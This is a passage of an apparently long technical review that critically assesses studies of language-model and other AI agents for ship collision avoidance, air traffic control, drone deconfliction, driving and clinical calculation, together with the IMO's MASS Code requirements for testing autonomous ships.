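A low collision count can be partly luck, and an examiner may notice bad technique before it causes an accident. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an adapted version of the basic course that NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, gives its trainees. Developers could practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises stayed hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each agent controlled simulated traffic for three 30-minute exams while an instructor wrote a report. A certified assessor then graded the agent as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and it had to be satisfactory in all four to pass.

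The trial tested two agents, neither of which was a language model. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searched for efficient flight paths. In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in everything, and Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination. The developers then revised Hawk using the instructors' comments, and in August 2025 it was satisfactory in everything except safety. If the August exam reused the January exercises, those exercises were no longer entirely hidden, since the developers had read reports on them.

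Both agents had kept the aircraft far enough apart and would have passed if scored automatically on that alone. But controllers learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation.

The same idea works at sea. After each manoeuvre, the simulator can calculate whether the ship would still pass clear if the system stopped working at that moment. An examiner should mark down a manoeuvre that relies on a second turn five minutes later, even if the final passing distance is perfect.

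Experts don't always agree on grades. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and others by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and instructors agreed about as closely on the agents as on the trainees. Carvell and colleagues reasonably treat this as good enough for assessment, but a tester should still use several examiners. Three half-hour exams are also far too few to measure rare accidents, so an exam can't replace the thousands of simulated encounters.

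### What the code for autonomous ships requires

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, known as the MASS Code. The voluntary code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a framework for gathering experience with the code was due to start in December 2026. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

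The text, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. None of the four arms represents a conventional ship, so a test for approval would need another arm in which qualified officers handle the same encounters in a simulator. The chapters on risk assessment, testing and collision avoidance set no maximum collision rate or minimum number of encounters. The applicant must agree on the criteria with the country that registers the ship, so a company could propose a four-arm test with its own sample sizes.

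The code is more specific about the kinds of evidence:

- The risk assessment must cover single failures and also events that affect several systems at once. A frozen radar track is one, since it can mislead the estimator, the planner and the guard together.
- Testing must include simulation, then tests of components, of how they work together and of the whole system. Remote operators must take part in realistic trials before certification.
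- An action to avoid a collision must follow the COLREGs and must not create another intolerable risk, such as a turn towards an anchored ship.
- Logs must contain enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and the operator must keep them for at least 30 days.

Once a ship's individual systems have passed and the authorities have accepted any simulation results, the ship can get a provisional certificate to sail within a fixed area and period during the final tests. A system that only advises an officer on board might not fall under the code, because the code defines autonomous equipment as equipment that can decide on control actions without human intervention.

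Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can also trigger a new survey. This matters when a shipowner rents the language model from an AI company, because a new version may behave differently in encounters that the old one handled well. The shipowner would need a contract that keeps the tested version available, or a test cheap enough to repeat with every update.

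## Results for ships

Ma and colleagues ran the ship experiment closest to a four-arm test. They tested two general language models with and without the tools of their own system, Navigation-GPT. The models did better with the tools, but the study used only a few simulated encounters and included no conventional planner.

### Navigation-GPT in the simulator

The training data come from radar, AIS and camera recordings that Wuhan University of Technology made in coastal water in 2024. They cover 500 ships over 27 kilometres, presumably the length of one stretch of water. Fine-tuning the small model on four graphics processors took 3 hours 15 minutes for encounter types and 7 hours 42 minutes for decisions. On decisions, the model improved little after about 1,150 steps of 32 examples, or roughly 37,000 of the 150,000 scenes. More scenes of the same kind would therefore probably not have helped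 much.

Experienced captains then judged a random sample of 500 outputs for reasonableness. Ma and colleagues don't report how many outputs the captains accepted, which might have been the paper's most useful number. The test scenes also came from the same recordings as the training scenes, so even a high score wouldn't show how well the model performs in other waters.

The simulations used a model of a 304.8-metre tanker. In the two-ship encounters, the target ship never changed course or speed, even when the rules required it to.

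| Encounter | What own ship did |
|---|---|
| Head-on, target ahead | Turned to starboard at 120 seconds and was clear by 280 |
| Head-on, target slightly to starboard | Began turning to starboard at 99 seconds and headed for its destination again at 750 |
| Crossing from starboard, small angle | Turned to starboard and finished the manoeuvre by 454 seconds |
| Crossing from starboard, large angle | Detected the risk at 287 seconds, made a larger turn and was clear by 640 |
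| Crossing from port | Held its course, turned to starboard at 355 seconds and was clear by 516 |
| Being overtaken | Held its course until 92 seconds, then turned to port |

The crossing from port is the most convincing of these. Under Rule 17, own ship had to hold its course, and it did so until the other ship had plainly failed to give way. It then turned to starboard, which was also correct, because under the same rule a stand-on ship should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side.

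In the first head-on encounter, the ships passed 0.16 nautical miles (about 296 metres) apart, which is less than own ship's length. Large ships do pass that close in narrow channels, but CORALL's minimum for open water is 0.2 nautical miles. The distance was small partly because the target ship held its course.

Navigation-GPT was far more cautious when another ship was overtaking, warning of an "imminent danger of collision" at a DCPA of 0.428 nautical miles, more than two and a half times the distance it had accepted in the head-on encounter. Despite the warning, the overtaking ship was only 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) away in the next printed advice. The figures in both pieces of advice imply a relative speed below one knot. But the gap shrank by about a third of a nautical mile in at most 158 seconds, which requires a relative speed above seven knots, so either the tools or the printed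 record must be wrong.

A three-ship encounter shows better why the calculation matters. Own ship heads due north at 8 knots, with two ships approaching from starboard at 10 and 6 knots. From the printed starting positions, the closest-approach formulas give these passing distances, assuming that own ship turns at once and keeps its speed:

| Own ship's course (degrees) | Distance from the faster ship (nautical miles) | Distance from the slower ship (nautical miles) |
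|---|---|---|
| 0 (present course) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Own ship has to give way to both other ships, and a turn to starboard is the natural choice. But own ship is on course to pass just ahead of them, so an eight-degree turn would put it on a collision course with one and bring it within about 50 metres of the other. A model that can recall the rule but can't do the arithmetic could easily make that turn. Navigation-GPT kept what Ma and colleagues call a safe distance from both ships.

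### With and without the tools

The comparison used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Each model steered one ship past two others that held their course and speed.

Without the tools, DeepSeek at first turned in good time and in the direction the COLREGs require, whichever side the targets were on. After own ship had avoided the targets, DeepSeek misjudged the situation, gave inaccurate DCPA values, and kept making unnecessary avoiding manoeuvres. GPT-4o behaved similarly.

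The tracks of both DeepSeek and GPT-4o became stable when the models used the tools. DeepSeek avoided both target ships in two encounters, one with the targets to starboard and one with them to port, and then headed for its destination. GPT-4o made larger turns than the other models, in one case recommending a course change from 30.4 to 60 degrees.

The tools reduced the number of needless turns. Such turns can be dangerous, but the paper reports no collisions with or without the tools, so these runs don't show that the tools prevented an accident.

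The results also don't show that better arithmetic made the difference. Besides calculating DCPA and TCPA, the toolset classifies the encounter and assesses the risk. A model that receives the message "no collision risk" could stop turning because of that message, without using the DCPA. To separate these effects, Ma and colleagues would have had to supply the DCPA and TCPA alone.

The tools left two problems unsolved. DeepSeek still confused port with starboard, and GPT-4o occasionally made similar mistakes. The paper doesn't report how often.

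The other problem is speed. DeepSeek took 58 seconds per decision on average because it wrote out long chains of reasoning, while Navigation-GPT took about 15 seconds. However, the 15-second figure is attributed in the discussion to the small fine-tuned model, so it may not include the time taken by the 72-billion-parameter model that controls the system.

Ma and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuned model, Navigation-GPT, "significantly outperforms" both general models, but they describe its performance as similar to that of the general models that also had tools. The second comparison is the fair one because Navigation-GPT always had its tools. Nobody ran it without them, so its own arithmetic remains untested. Fine-tuning made the answers faster and closer to the language sailors use. The general models were far weaker than those of late 2026, which make fewer calculation errors and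 might gain less from the tools.

### The fishing nets

To test how Navigation-GPT handles surprises, Ma and colleagues added a sentence to its input: "a large area of fishing nets suddenly appears on the starboard side". The small fine-tuned model followed the COLREGs and recommended a turn to starboard, into the nets. The large model overrode that recommendation and recommended slowing down or stopping. In another run, with nets ahead and to starboard, the large model replaced the small model's recommended turn with one to port. In a third test, a ship that the sensors had missed appeared on radar after 233 seconds, and Navigation-GPT replanned around it.

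The general model slowed down for nets although no programmer had written an instruction to do so, which is an example of the flexibility that advocates hope for. The specialist model would have steered into the hazard. This is a reason not to replace the large general model with a small one trained only on ordinary encounters.

But the test left out the hardest part, which is detecting the nets. The model received their position in a clear sentence. A conventional planner given the same information might have coped as well. The planner by Patil and colleagues already treats shallow water as a stationary obstacle and could treat nets the same way. The language model's advantage would then be that a lookout can report the nets in plain words, without anyone drawing them on a chart. That could be valuable on a busy bridge, but it's a smaller advantage than solving a problem that conventional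 software can't.

### Whether Navigation-GPT is robust

The evidence is too limited to show that Navigation-GPT handles varied, unexpected or faulty inputs reliably, although the paper's title calls it robust. Ma and colleagues tested it on 13 simulated tracks, including the unusual cases. Even if none ended in a collision and the encounters were a random sample of real traffic, the true collision rate could still be about one in five. The unexpected inputs were two cases with nets and one with a late radar contact, and the paper mentions others left out for lack of space. Ma and colleagues didn't test faulty inputs such as a frozen radar track or a tool that returns nothing.

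They also did not measure whether the system is safer than the alternatives. They rate its decisions in encounters of three or more ships as comparable to those of humans and common optimisation methods, but they did not test either. They describe the fine-tuned model's output as free from hallucinations, although some of the DCPA and TCPA values in their printed examples are wrong.

The study shows that a language model with tools can steer a simulated ship through a range of encounters and sometimes adapt to an unusual one. This result is useful, but it would hold even if one encounter in ten went badly.

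### CORALL and its predecessor

Agyei and colleagues first presented a simpler system, in June 2025. Once a second, GPT-4 received a risk score, the distance at closest approach (DCPA), the time until closest approach (TCPA), the range and an angle, and decided whether to turn. They tested it in four encounters with one other ship: head-on, overtaking, and crossing from either side. GPT-4's ship travelled at about 32 knots. They report correct decisions in all four encounters, but they ran no other system for comparison.

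One of those decisions is doubtful. In the crossing from port, the target was 407 metres away and 53 seconds from the closest approach.

| Measure | Value in the encounter | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Range | 407 metres | 1,000 metres |
| TCPA | 53 seconds | 60 seconds |
| DCPA | 296 metres | 250 metres |

Three of the four measures had passed the designers' own thresholds, although the paper describes the figures as near the thresholds but not beyond them. GPT-4 still called the risk "manageable" and held its course. By then, Rule 17 would probably have allowed own ship to act, since the other ship showed no sign of giving way.

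Agyei and colleagues ran the later system, CORALL, on all 22 Imazu problems with simulated wind and waves, and it avoided a collision in every one. They judged compliance with the rules from what the ship did, and they acknowledge that experienced mariners haven't checked the manoeuvres.

Experienced mariners would probably object that the turns come late. The steering software multiplies the model's decision by a weight that depends on the range. With the published settings, that weight is zero beyond half a nautical mile, so the model's earlier decisions have no effect on the ship's course. In the head-on problem, the ships close at 35 knots and are 51 seconds from colliding when they reach that range. That is hard to reconcile with Rule 8, which calls for action in ample time. The paper prints the decision that it credits with preventing this collision, but according to the TCPA in that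 decision, the ships had already passed each other.

A more worrying fault is that the explanations sometimes assign one vessel's figures to another. In problem 7, the prompt gives the first vessel a risk of 0.65, a range of 0.48 nautical miles and a DCPA of 0.3. The model's reply assigns all three figures to the second vessel, whose risk was 0.62. In problem 22, it assigns the first vessel's figures to the third. Both times the model chose a turn to starboard, and the ship passed safely. But the explanations are supposed to let an officer check the decision, and these would have directed the officer to the wrong ship. A program that compared each figure in the reply with the prompt would have caught both errors.

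### How fast CORALL runs

To see whether CORALL could run in real time, Agyei and colleagues put its software on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small and inexpensive computer, and connected it to a simulated ship on a laptop. They ran only problem 22, which has three targets. The language model took 0.64 seconds per decision on average, within the one second allowed. The control loop averaged 3 milliseconds, within the 10 allowed.

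Some model calls took longer than a second. Two ships closing at 35 knots get 18 metres closer each second, so occasional delays of that size hardly matter. A lost connection would matter more, because the language model ran on OpenAI's servers and the small computer handled only the rest of the software. The test therefore shows that CORALL is fast enough with a good data link, but a ship in mid-ocean may not have one.

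Agyei and colleagues expect a model on board to be faster, though they didn't test one. *Deploying Efficient LLM Agents on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* proposes an onboard system with a 14-billion-parameter model, MARTIAN, that can call outside functions. The model is meant to run on a more powerful computer from the same Jetson family. Its developers trained it on 21,800 checked examples of step-by-step reasoning.

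### What CORALL's ablation removes

CORALL's ablation study removes risk figures and measures the effect, though this may not answer the main question. It tests eight configurations on two of the 22 problems, problem 1 (a simple head-on encounter) and problem 15 (three targets). Each score is the percentage of the language model's decisions that were correct.

| Configuration | Problem 1 | Problem 15 |
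|---|---|---|
| Full risk score (DCPA, TCPA and range) | 96.7 | 85.0 |
| Score without DCPA | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| Score without TCPA | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| Score without range | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| DCPA only | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| TCPA only | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| Shorter instructions | 88.3 | 80.0 |
| Different rule for ranking targets | 88.3 | 75.0 |

Every configuration keeps at least the DCPA or the TCPA, so the study can't show how the model would do if it had to work out the risk itself. The model may also still have seen figures that were removed from the combined risk score. CORALL's prompt lists the DCPA, TCPA and range separately as well as the score, and the paper doesn't make clear whether removing a figure from the score also removed it from the prompt.

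Agyei and colleagues suggest that the model compensates for missing figures by reasoning about the geometry. They may be right, but the model may never have needed most of the figures. In a head-on encounter, the right answer is to turn to starboard whether the DCPA is 0.1 or 0.2 nautical miles. A better test would include encounters that look alike but call for different decisions, such as one in which the target will pass safely and one in which it won't.

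The paper also reports a marginal benefit from the full score in problem 15, but the sample is too small to support it. All the scores are consistent with 60 decisions per configuration, so the gap between 85% and 80% would be three decisions. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, and successive decisions in one encounter aren't independent.

The error rates deserve more attention than the differences between them. With everything in place, the model was wrong in about one decision in seven in problem 15, yet the ship avoided all three targets. Perhaps most of the wrong decisions came while the targets were more than half a nautical mile away, when the steering software ignored them, or a correct decision a second later made up for each one. Either way, a ship can follow a safe track despite many wrong decisions, and the same decisions might be less safe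 with a different steering system. The paper treats 80% as acceptable without justifying that figure, and it doesn't explain how decisions were judged correct.

### More detail and a longer memory

Silwal and Dubey (2025), in *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in five encounters with several vessels, giving each model a minimal, moderate or detailed description of the situation. They measured collisions, distance travelled and compliance with the COLREGs. They ran ten trials per condition, or 450 in total if they ran every combination, whereas the developers of Navigation-GPT and CORALL appear not to have repeated their runs for most encounters.

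ChatGPT and Claude generally avoided collisions, while DeepSeek's results depended on how clear the description was. All three made decisions that didn't fit the rules. A ship's track is therefore not enough to judge a system, because the ship can avoid every other vessel and still do things that other crews wouldn't expect.

A model with no collisions in ten trials could still have a true collision rate of 26%. The study also compares language models and descriptions only with each other, so it can't show what an estimator would add.

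*Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for COLREGs-Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel Navigation* (Silwal, 2026), a master's thesis at Missouri State University, extends the work with three studies. One again varies the amount of detail in the prompt, without giving the model examples to follow. Another adds information about how the encounter has developed over time. In the third, the language model decides which information to keep in its context. The thesis then combines these ideas with a rule-based program that checks the model's decisions.

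Silwal found that prompts describing only the present moment were not enough for reliable navigation, and that adding information about earlier moments made decisions better and more consistent. This offers another explanation for the needless manoeuvres in the Navigation-GPT study. DeepSeek and GPT-4o may have kept turning because they failed to track which ships they had already passed. A correct TCPA would fix that, since it turns negative once a ship has passed, but a short record of the last few minutes might also work. An experiment comparing models given the record, the TCPA estimator, both, or neither would show which matters more.

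The complete system brought the simulated vessel through complex encounters in compliance with the COLREGs. That is encouraging for the design, but the rule-based program may account for much of the success. To find out, a tester would need to know how often the program rejected the model's choice, and how the vessel would have done if the same program had checked a much simpler planner.

A model that manages its own context doesn't have to read hundreds of outdated figures, but it can drop a ship that later becomes dangerous. The list of tracked ships should therefore stay outside the model's control.

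### Hazards in a camera picture

In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues published the only study in this group that went beyond simulation. It tests one half of the hybrid design, whether a model can recognise a hazard that geometry doesn't reveal and choose a sensible path. It doesn't test the other half, a collision-risk estimator, and its scenes involve no calculation of how two ships will pass.

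The 40 harbour pictures show four kinds of hazard, with ten of each. The diver-down flags and the people in the water were real. An image generator added the fires and the warning signs. The models had to describe the hazard, explain why it mattered and suggest what to do, and GPT-5 marked the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had the best score, 0.866, and took 59 seconds per picture. GPT-4.1 scored 0.830 in under six seconds.

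The models did much worse on the real hazards than on the artificial ones. Of the answers about diver-down flags, 63.7% fell in the lowest quarter of all scores, compared with 1.4% of the answers about fires. Flames fill much of a picture, while a flag on a buoy is small and easily mistaken for an ordinary marker. Some of the poor answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so they seemed like good seamanship even though the model hadn't detected the flag.

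Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people marked which of up to 15 paths they found acceptable, or whether the boat should stay where it was. An action counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it.

| Method | Acceptable choices | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with little reasoning, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% |
| Always stay in place | 45% | 38% |
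| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% |

The language model clearly did better in this sample, but it still chose an unacceptable action in 13 of 40 scenes. Its score of 68% is probably slightly too high, because it was the best of 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting, all tested on the same pictures. The 95% confidence interval of 52% to 80% doesn't account for that selection, and it overlaps with the intervals of both simple rules.

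For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues also calculated how each choice would change the boat's distance from the flames after one minute at one knot. The model's choices would increase the distance by 3.5 metres on average, while holding course would reduce it by 4.3 metres. One scene, with an increase of 19.5 metres, accounts for much of the gain, and the average for the other nine is about 1.7 metres.

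The water trial consisted of five runs with a small research boat, milliAmpère, in a sheltered harbour where a diver-down flag flew from a buoy. A person raised the alarm manually, the model chose a path, and the boat followed it until a remote operator took over and steered it to the dock with a joystick. In the run the paper describes in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path up the middle of the channel, away from the buoy.

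The trial showed that the parts can work together on a real vessel, which a simulation cannot establish, but its five successes are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, longer than some operators would need to take over. The trial also omitted the automatic alarm, involved no other moving ships and used a hazard the organisers chose beforehand.

The operators' comments may be the most practical result. They wanted a few words instead of a paragraph, the hazard marked in the camera image, and a constant display of who was in control. Long explanations, which researchers often present as an advantage of language models, could get in the way during an emergency.

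### The ship studies side by side

| Study | What it compared | Number of runs | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Navigation-GPT | Two general models with and without a set of tools; a fine-tuned system with the tools | 13 tracks for the full system and a few for the other models | The tools probably reduce needless turns. It gives no collision rate. |
| Agyei and colleagues, early system | Nothing; GPT-4 always received the risk figures | Four encounters | The design can work with one target. |
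| Agyei and colleagues, CORALL | Eight configurations, all with some risk figures | 22 problems, one of them repeated for timing; two in the ablation | The system can get through the standard problems. The value of the risk figures remains unknown. |
| Silwal and Dubey | Three models and three levels of detail | Ten trials per condition | Avoiding collisions doesn't guarantee compliance, and some models depend heavily on the description. |
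| Silwal | Prompts with and without earlier events; a system with a rule-based check | Simulations across varied encounters | Information about earlier events helps. The model's share of the final result is unclear. |
| Christensen and colleagues | 21 model settings and several geometric rules | 40 pictures, ten simulated fires and five runs on the water | A model can recognise some hazards that geometry misses, but it overlooks small ones. |

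## Results in aviation, driving and medicine

The ship experiments do not clearly show how much the calculation itself contributes, because the tools either did several jobs at once or were present in every version of the system. Researchers have built similar systems to keep aircraft apart, drive cars and calculate medical scores, and some of their experiments have more runs or better comparisons.

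### Air traffic agents that call functions

Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024), in *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, had language models control simulated air traffic. The design resembles that of Navigation-GPT. One tool gave the agent every aircraft's position, speed and altitude, and another gave the DCPA and TCPA of each pair on course to come too close. Other tools let the agent watch the traffic for a set time and send commands to the aircraft. Some versions could also search an "experience library" of notes on how an agent had solved similar conflicts.

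The test had 120 conflicts among two to four aircraft, and each would end in a collision if nobody intervened. Either one agent did all the work, or a planner, an executor and a verifier shared it.

| Model and design | Collisions | Came too close | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 4 | 4 | 112 |
| GPT-4o, one agent with library | 0 | 1 | 119 |
| GPT-4o, three agents, with or without library | 4 | 0 | 116 |
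| Llama 3 70B, one agent | 13 | 45 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B, one agent with library | 6 | 23 | 91 |
| Llama 3 70B, three agents, with or without library | 2 | 3 | 115 |

The best result, 119 out of 120, probably overstates the agent's ability. The library held 110 documents "out of a possible 120", and there were also 120 test conflicts, so the agent seems to have had notes on the same conflicts it was trying to solve. GPT-4o's score of 112 without the library is a fairer measure.

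Andriuškevičius and Sun then improved the instructions and reran only the eight failures, and the single GPT-4o agent resolved all eight. Because they did not rerun the 112 successes, it is unknown whether the new instructions would have made any of those fail. Some of the eight failures might also have disappeared on a second attempt with the old instructions.

This was a closed-loop test, but it didn't isolate the tools, because every agent had them. It also had no conventional program for comparison.

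The failures are more useful to a ship designer than the success rates. In one, a Llama planner sent two aircraft to 15,500 and 16,000 feet and stated that the 500-foot gap was more than the required 2,000 feet. In another, an agent misread a tool's output and assumed that an aircraft passing through an altitude would level off there. The GPT-4o executor sometimes ignored instructions to hold an altitude and sent commands only to the aircraft that had to change altitude. In each case the agent had the right information and misused it. A program that compared the planned separation with the minimum would have caught the first error.

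The success rates transfer poorly to ships because the agents could command every aircraft in the conflict, while a ship's agent controls only its own ship. The agents also tended to change altitude, which a ship cannot do.

Speed depended heavily on hardware. With the Llama model, a commercial service read about 38,500 tokens a second, while a university cluster read about 10. Andriuškevičius and Sun estimate that a four-aircraft conflict would take over ten minutes on the cluster. A ship that lost its data link and had to use a slow onboard computer could face the same problem.

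### A comparison with a small neural network

*Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents* (Xue, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a later study from NASA's Ames Research Center, compared a language model with a small neural network that handles only numbers. The ship experiments included no such comparison. The language model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. A conventional program projected the aircraft's path forward and called the agent only if it found a conflict with one of five other aircraft. The agent then chose one of five heading changes, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right.

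| Agent | Flights that reached their destination without a collision (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Untrained neural network (roughly random turns) | 64.3% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 65.9% |
| GPT-2 after reinforcement learning | 94.8% |
| Neural network after reinforcement learning | 96.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the flights succeeded even with roughly random turns, so a success rate from this simulator means little without a baseline. The gap between the two trained agents, GPT-2 and a small neural network, could be due to chance. But the small network made fewer needless turns and has only about 12,000 adjustable values, while the researchers trained more than seven million in GPT-2. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of up to 96.1% for the "deconfliction agent", but the small network achieved that rate, not GPT-2.

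Xue and colleagues value language models for their ability to talk to controllers in ordinary language, and don't claim that the models outperform traditional methods. But when they tested a separate agent that turns written instructions into simulator commands, the best version got only 71% right. On a ship, an agent should therefore pass a heading to the steering software as a number in a fixed field, rather than as a sentence that another model has to interpret.

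The conflict detector ran in every version, so its contribution is unknown. The results suggest that, at least in simple traffic, a language model isn't needed to choose the turn once a conventional program has found the conflict.

### How far training alone can go

A designer could train the model on the task instead of adding a tool. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, did this for delivery drones over a simulated Texas city. Qwen-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with no collision-risk tool, received a description of the nearby traffic and told each drone to accelerate, hold its speed or slow down.

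In supervised training, the model learned from about 38,000 recorded situations to copy the action prescribed by a fixed set of if–then rules. In reinforcement learning, it produced several replies to each situation and earned a higher reward for those that matched the rules. In new situations, the untrained model chose the prescribed action 27% of the time, the supervised version 88% and the reinforcement-trained version 53%.

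They then ran each version ten times in three closed-loop scenarios. The model controlled ten drones and the rules controlled the rest. The table gives the number of near mid-air collisions per run that involved at least one of the model's drones and, in brackets, the reported share of the model's drones that finished safely.

| Scenario | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
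| A | 3.5 (12%) | 1.0 (77%) | 1.7 (57%) |
| B | 3.4 (20%) | 1.9 (62%) | 3.0 (27%) |
| C | 4.0 (5%) | 1.9 (52%) | 2.3 (42%) |

Supervised training cut near collisions by 44–71%, but there was still at least one per run on average. An agent that answers 88% of single questions correctly can still be far from safe over a whole flight.

The near-collision counts are more reliable than the success rates. In scenario B, the paper reports a mean success rate of 0.20 for the untrained model, with a standard deviation of 0.56. A rate between 0 and 1 can't vary that much around a mean of 0.20, so the calculation or the label must be wrong.

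The untrained model may also have been at an unfair disadvantage. It matched the rules only 27% of the time, while guessing among the three possible actions would match them about a third of the time. Sharifi and colleagues limited replies to 10 tokens to save time, so a model trained to write out mathematics may often have run out of space before naming an action. AgentDrive's physics questions had a similar problem.

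The bigger gap is that the paper doesn't test a fleet flown entirely by the rules, and it lists a comparison with rule-based methods as future work. According to the paper, those rules keep the drones safely apart in all the simulated scenarios. The trained model copies the rule-based program imperfectly and takes about 0.2 seconds per drone to reply. As with AIS-LLM, running the program is usually better than training a model to copy it.

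### Driving agents with tools

Driving studies give little evidence on what a collision tool adds. *AgentThink* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that can read images to call tools that detect objects, predict their movements and map the road. At each reasoning step, the model assessed whether it had enough information or needed a tool. Its accuracy on a set of questions about driving scenes was 71.35%, compared with 37.81% for the model it was built from.

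The original model had neither the tools nor the extra training, so that comparison can't separate their effects. An earlier driving model, trained to reason step by step but not to call tools, scored about nine points lower than AgentThink. If the two are otherwise comparable, most of the improvement came from training. The test also wasn't closed-loop, because the model's answers didn't control a car.

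When the researchers forced tool calls through instructions alone, the model often chose tools that didn't suit the question. This is less of a reason to avoid compulsory calls on a ship, where the software can require a specific calculation for every target.

According to *GAPL* (2026), handing a car's path to a conventional planner improves numerical precision but leaves the language model without feedback on the effects of its decisions. This criticism also applies to hybrids at sea, although estimator results for trial courses would give a ship's model some of that feedback.

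Closed-loop driving tests can also produce misleading scores. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) describes agents in which a language model does all the driving and is told to treat any time to collision below two seconds as dangerous. Many had high success rates, often better than those of programs trained by reinforcement learning, because they drove very slowly and almost never changed lanes. The fastest of them had the lowest success rate. A ship agent could get an equally misleading score by stopping whenever another vessel appeared.

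The baseline in Wu and colleagues' motorway tests had neither the collision predictor nor the language model's suggestions, so the tests can't separate the predictor's effect from that of the suggestions. The closed-loop tests of indoor robots with and without a depth-measuring guard isolate the effect of a collision check better than any of these driving studies.

### Whether a model can absorb the calculation

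If a model could learn to estimate time to collision from a picture, it might not need to call a tool. In *MoRAL*, Govindarajulu Kaliamurthi and Liu (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter "teacher" model the time to collision and the braking distance, both calculated by ordinary software, and had it write out its reasoning about thousands of road scenes. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter "student" model on 57,696 of these explanations and tested it without the calculated figures.

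The student received a front camera image and an overhead map of the scene. Colours on the map showed distance, and wedges showed which way objects were moving and roughly how fast. The time to collision determined the correct action: an emergency stop below 1.5 seconds, ordinary braking below 3, watching closely below 5, and otherwise carrying on.

The student model ordered an emergency stop in 47.8% of real emergencies (77 of 161), compared with 10.8% for an untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The paper also reports how often each model ordered a stop when it shouldn't have, giving a range because the rate depended on the correct action.

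| Model | Emergency stops in real emergencies | Emergency stops in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 10.8% | 9–13% |
| Trained student, 2 billion parameters | 47.8% | 37–48% |

The student therefore braked hard almost as often when there was no emergency. Based on 161 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 40% to 56%, which overlaps with its false alarm rate. Training made it much more likely to brake, but these figures are little evidence that it could tell emergencies from other cases. Govindarajulu Kaliamurthi and Liu call the false alarms "phantom braking" and conclude that the model is unsuitable for unsupervised use, even as an adviser.

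The student model learned to read the map, which the untrained models could hardly do. It was good at identifying which zones contained something. However, only 58% of its distance estimates were within 20% of the true value, and any error in distance causes an error in the estimated time to collision.

Closing speed is a harder problem, because the wedges come in only three sizes. The middle size covers everything from 2 to 6 metres per second. An object eight metres away with that wedge could be 1.3 seconds from a collision or four seconds, so the same wedge could call for an emergency stop, ordinary braking or just watching. A model can't reproduce a calculation accurately if the picture leaves out one of the inputs. (The student did receive its own car's speed as text, which helps with stationary objects.)

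The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model can learn to do the calculation itself. To find out, Govindarajulu Kaliamurthi and Liu would have had to give the student model exact speeds, test it with and without the calculated time to collision, and measure the error in the times it worked out itself. They plan to measure that error in future work.

The student model was also slow. It took 5.7 seconds per scene on a laptop's graphics processor, so a car 1.5 seconds from a collision would have crashed before the answer arrived. A computer can calculate the time to collision directly, by dividing distance by speed, in a tiny fraction of a millisecond.

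An earlier version also shows how a model can come to depend on supplied data. Describing the detected objects in text gave the best score of any untrained setup, but the model failed completely when the text was removed. Anyone testing a ship's hybrid system should switch the estimator off partway through some encounters to check that the agent alerts the officer instead of continuing without the figures.

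### Clinical calculators

Medicine has the clearest evidence that calculation tools help. Doctors use many small formulas, such as one that estimates how well a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man, the result in millilitres per minute is

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine level)

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. An 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.4 gets 25.2. A language model can take the wrong weight from the patient's notes, use the wrong formula or make an arithmetic slip.

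Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, first gave ChatGPT 48 calculation tasks. It answered incorrectly in a third of 212 trials. They then compared three kinds of help over 10,000 trials: looking up reference material, writing and running code, and calling purpose-built medical calculators. The purpose-built calculators worked best. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a review, gives these error rates from the study:

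| Agent | Without help | With purpose-built calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama | 88% | 16% |
| Based on GPT | 64% | 4.8% |

These trials isolate the tool's effect much better than the ship and driving studies do, and the reduction is far too large to be due to chance. However, the models are old, and the reduction would probably be smaller with current ones.

The advantage over code is probably due to the formulas, which a model that writes its own program still has to remember.

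### Current results on MedCalc-Bench

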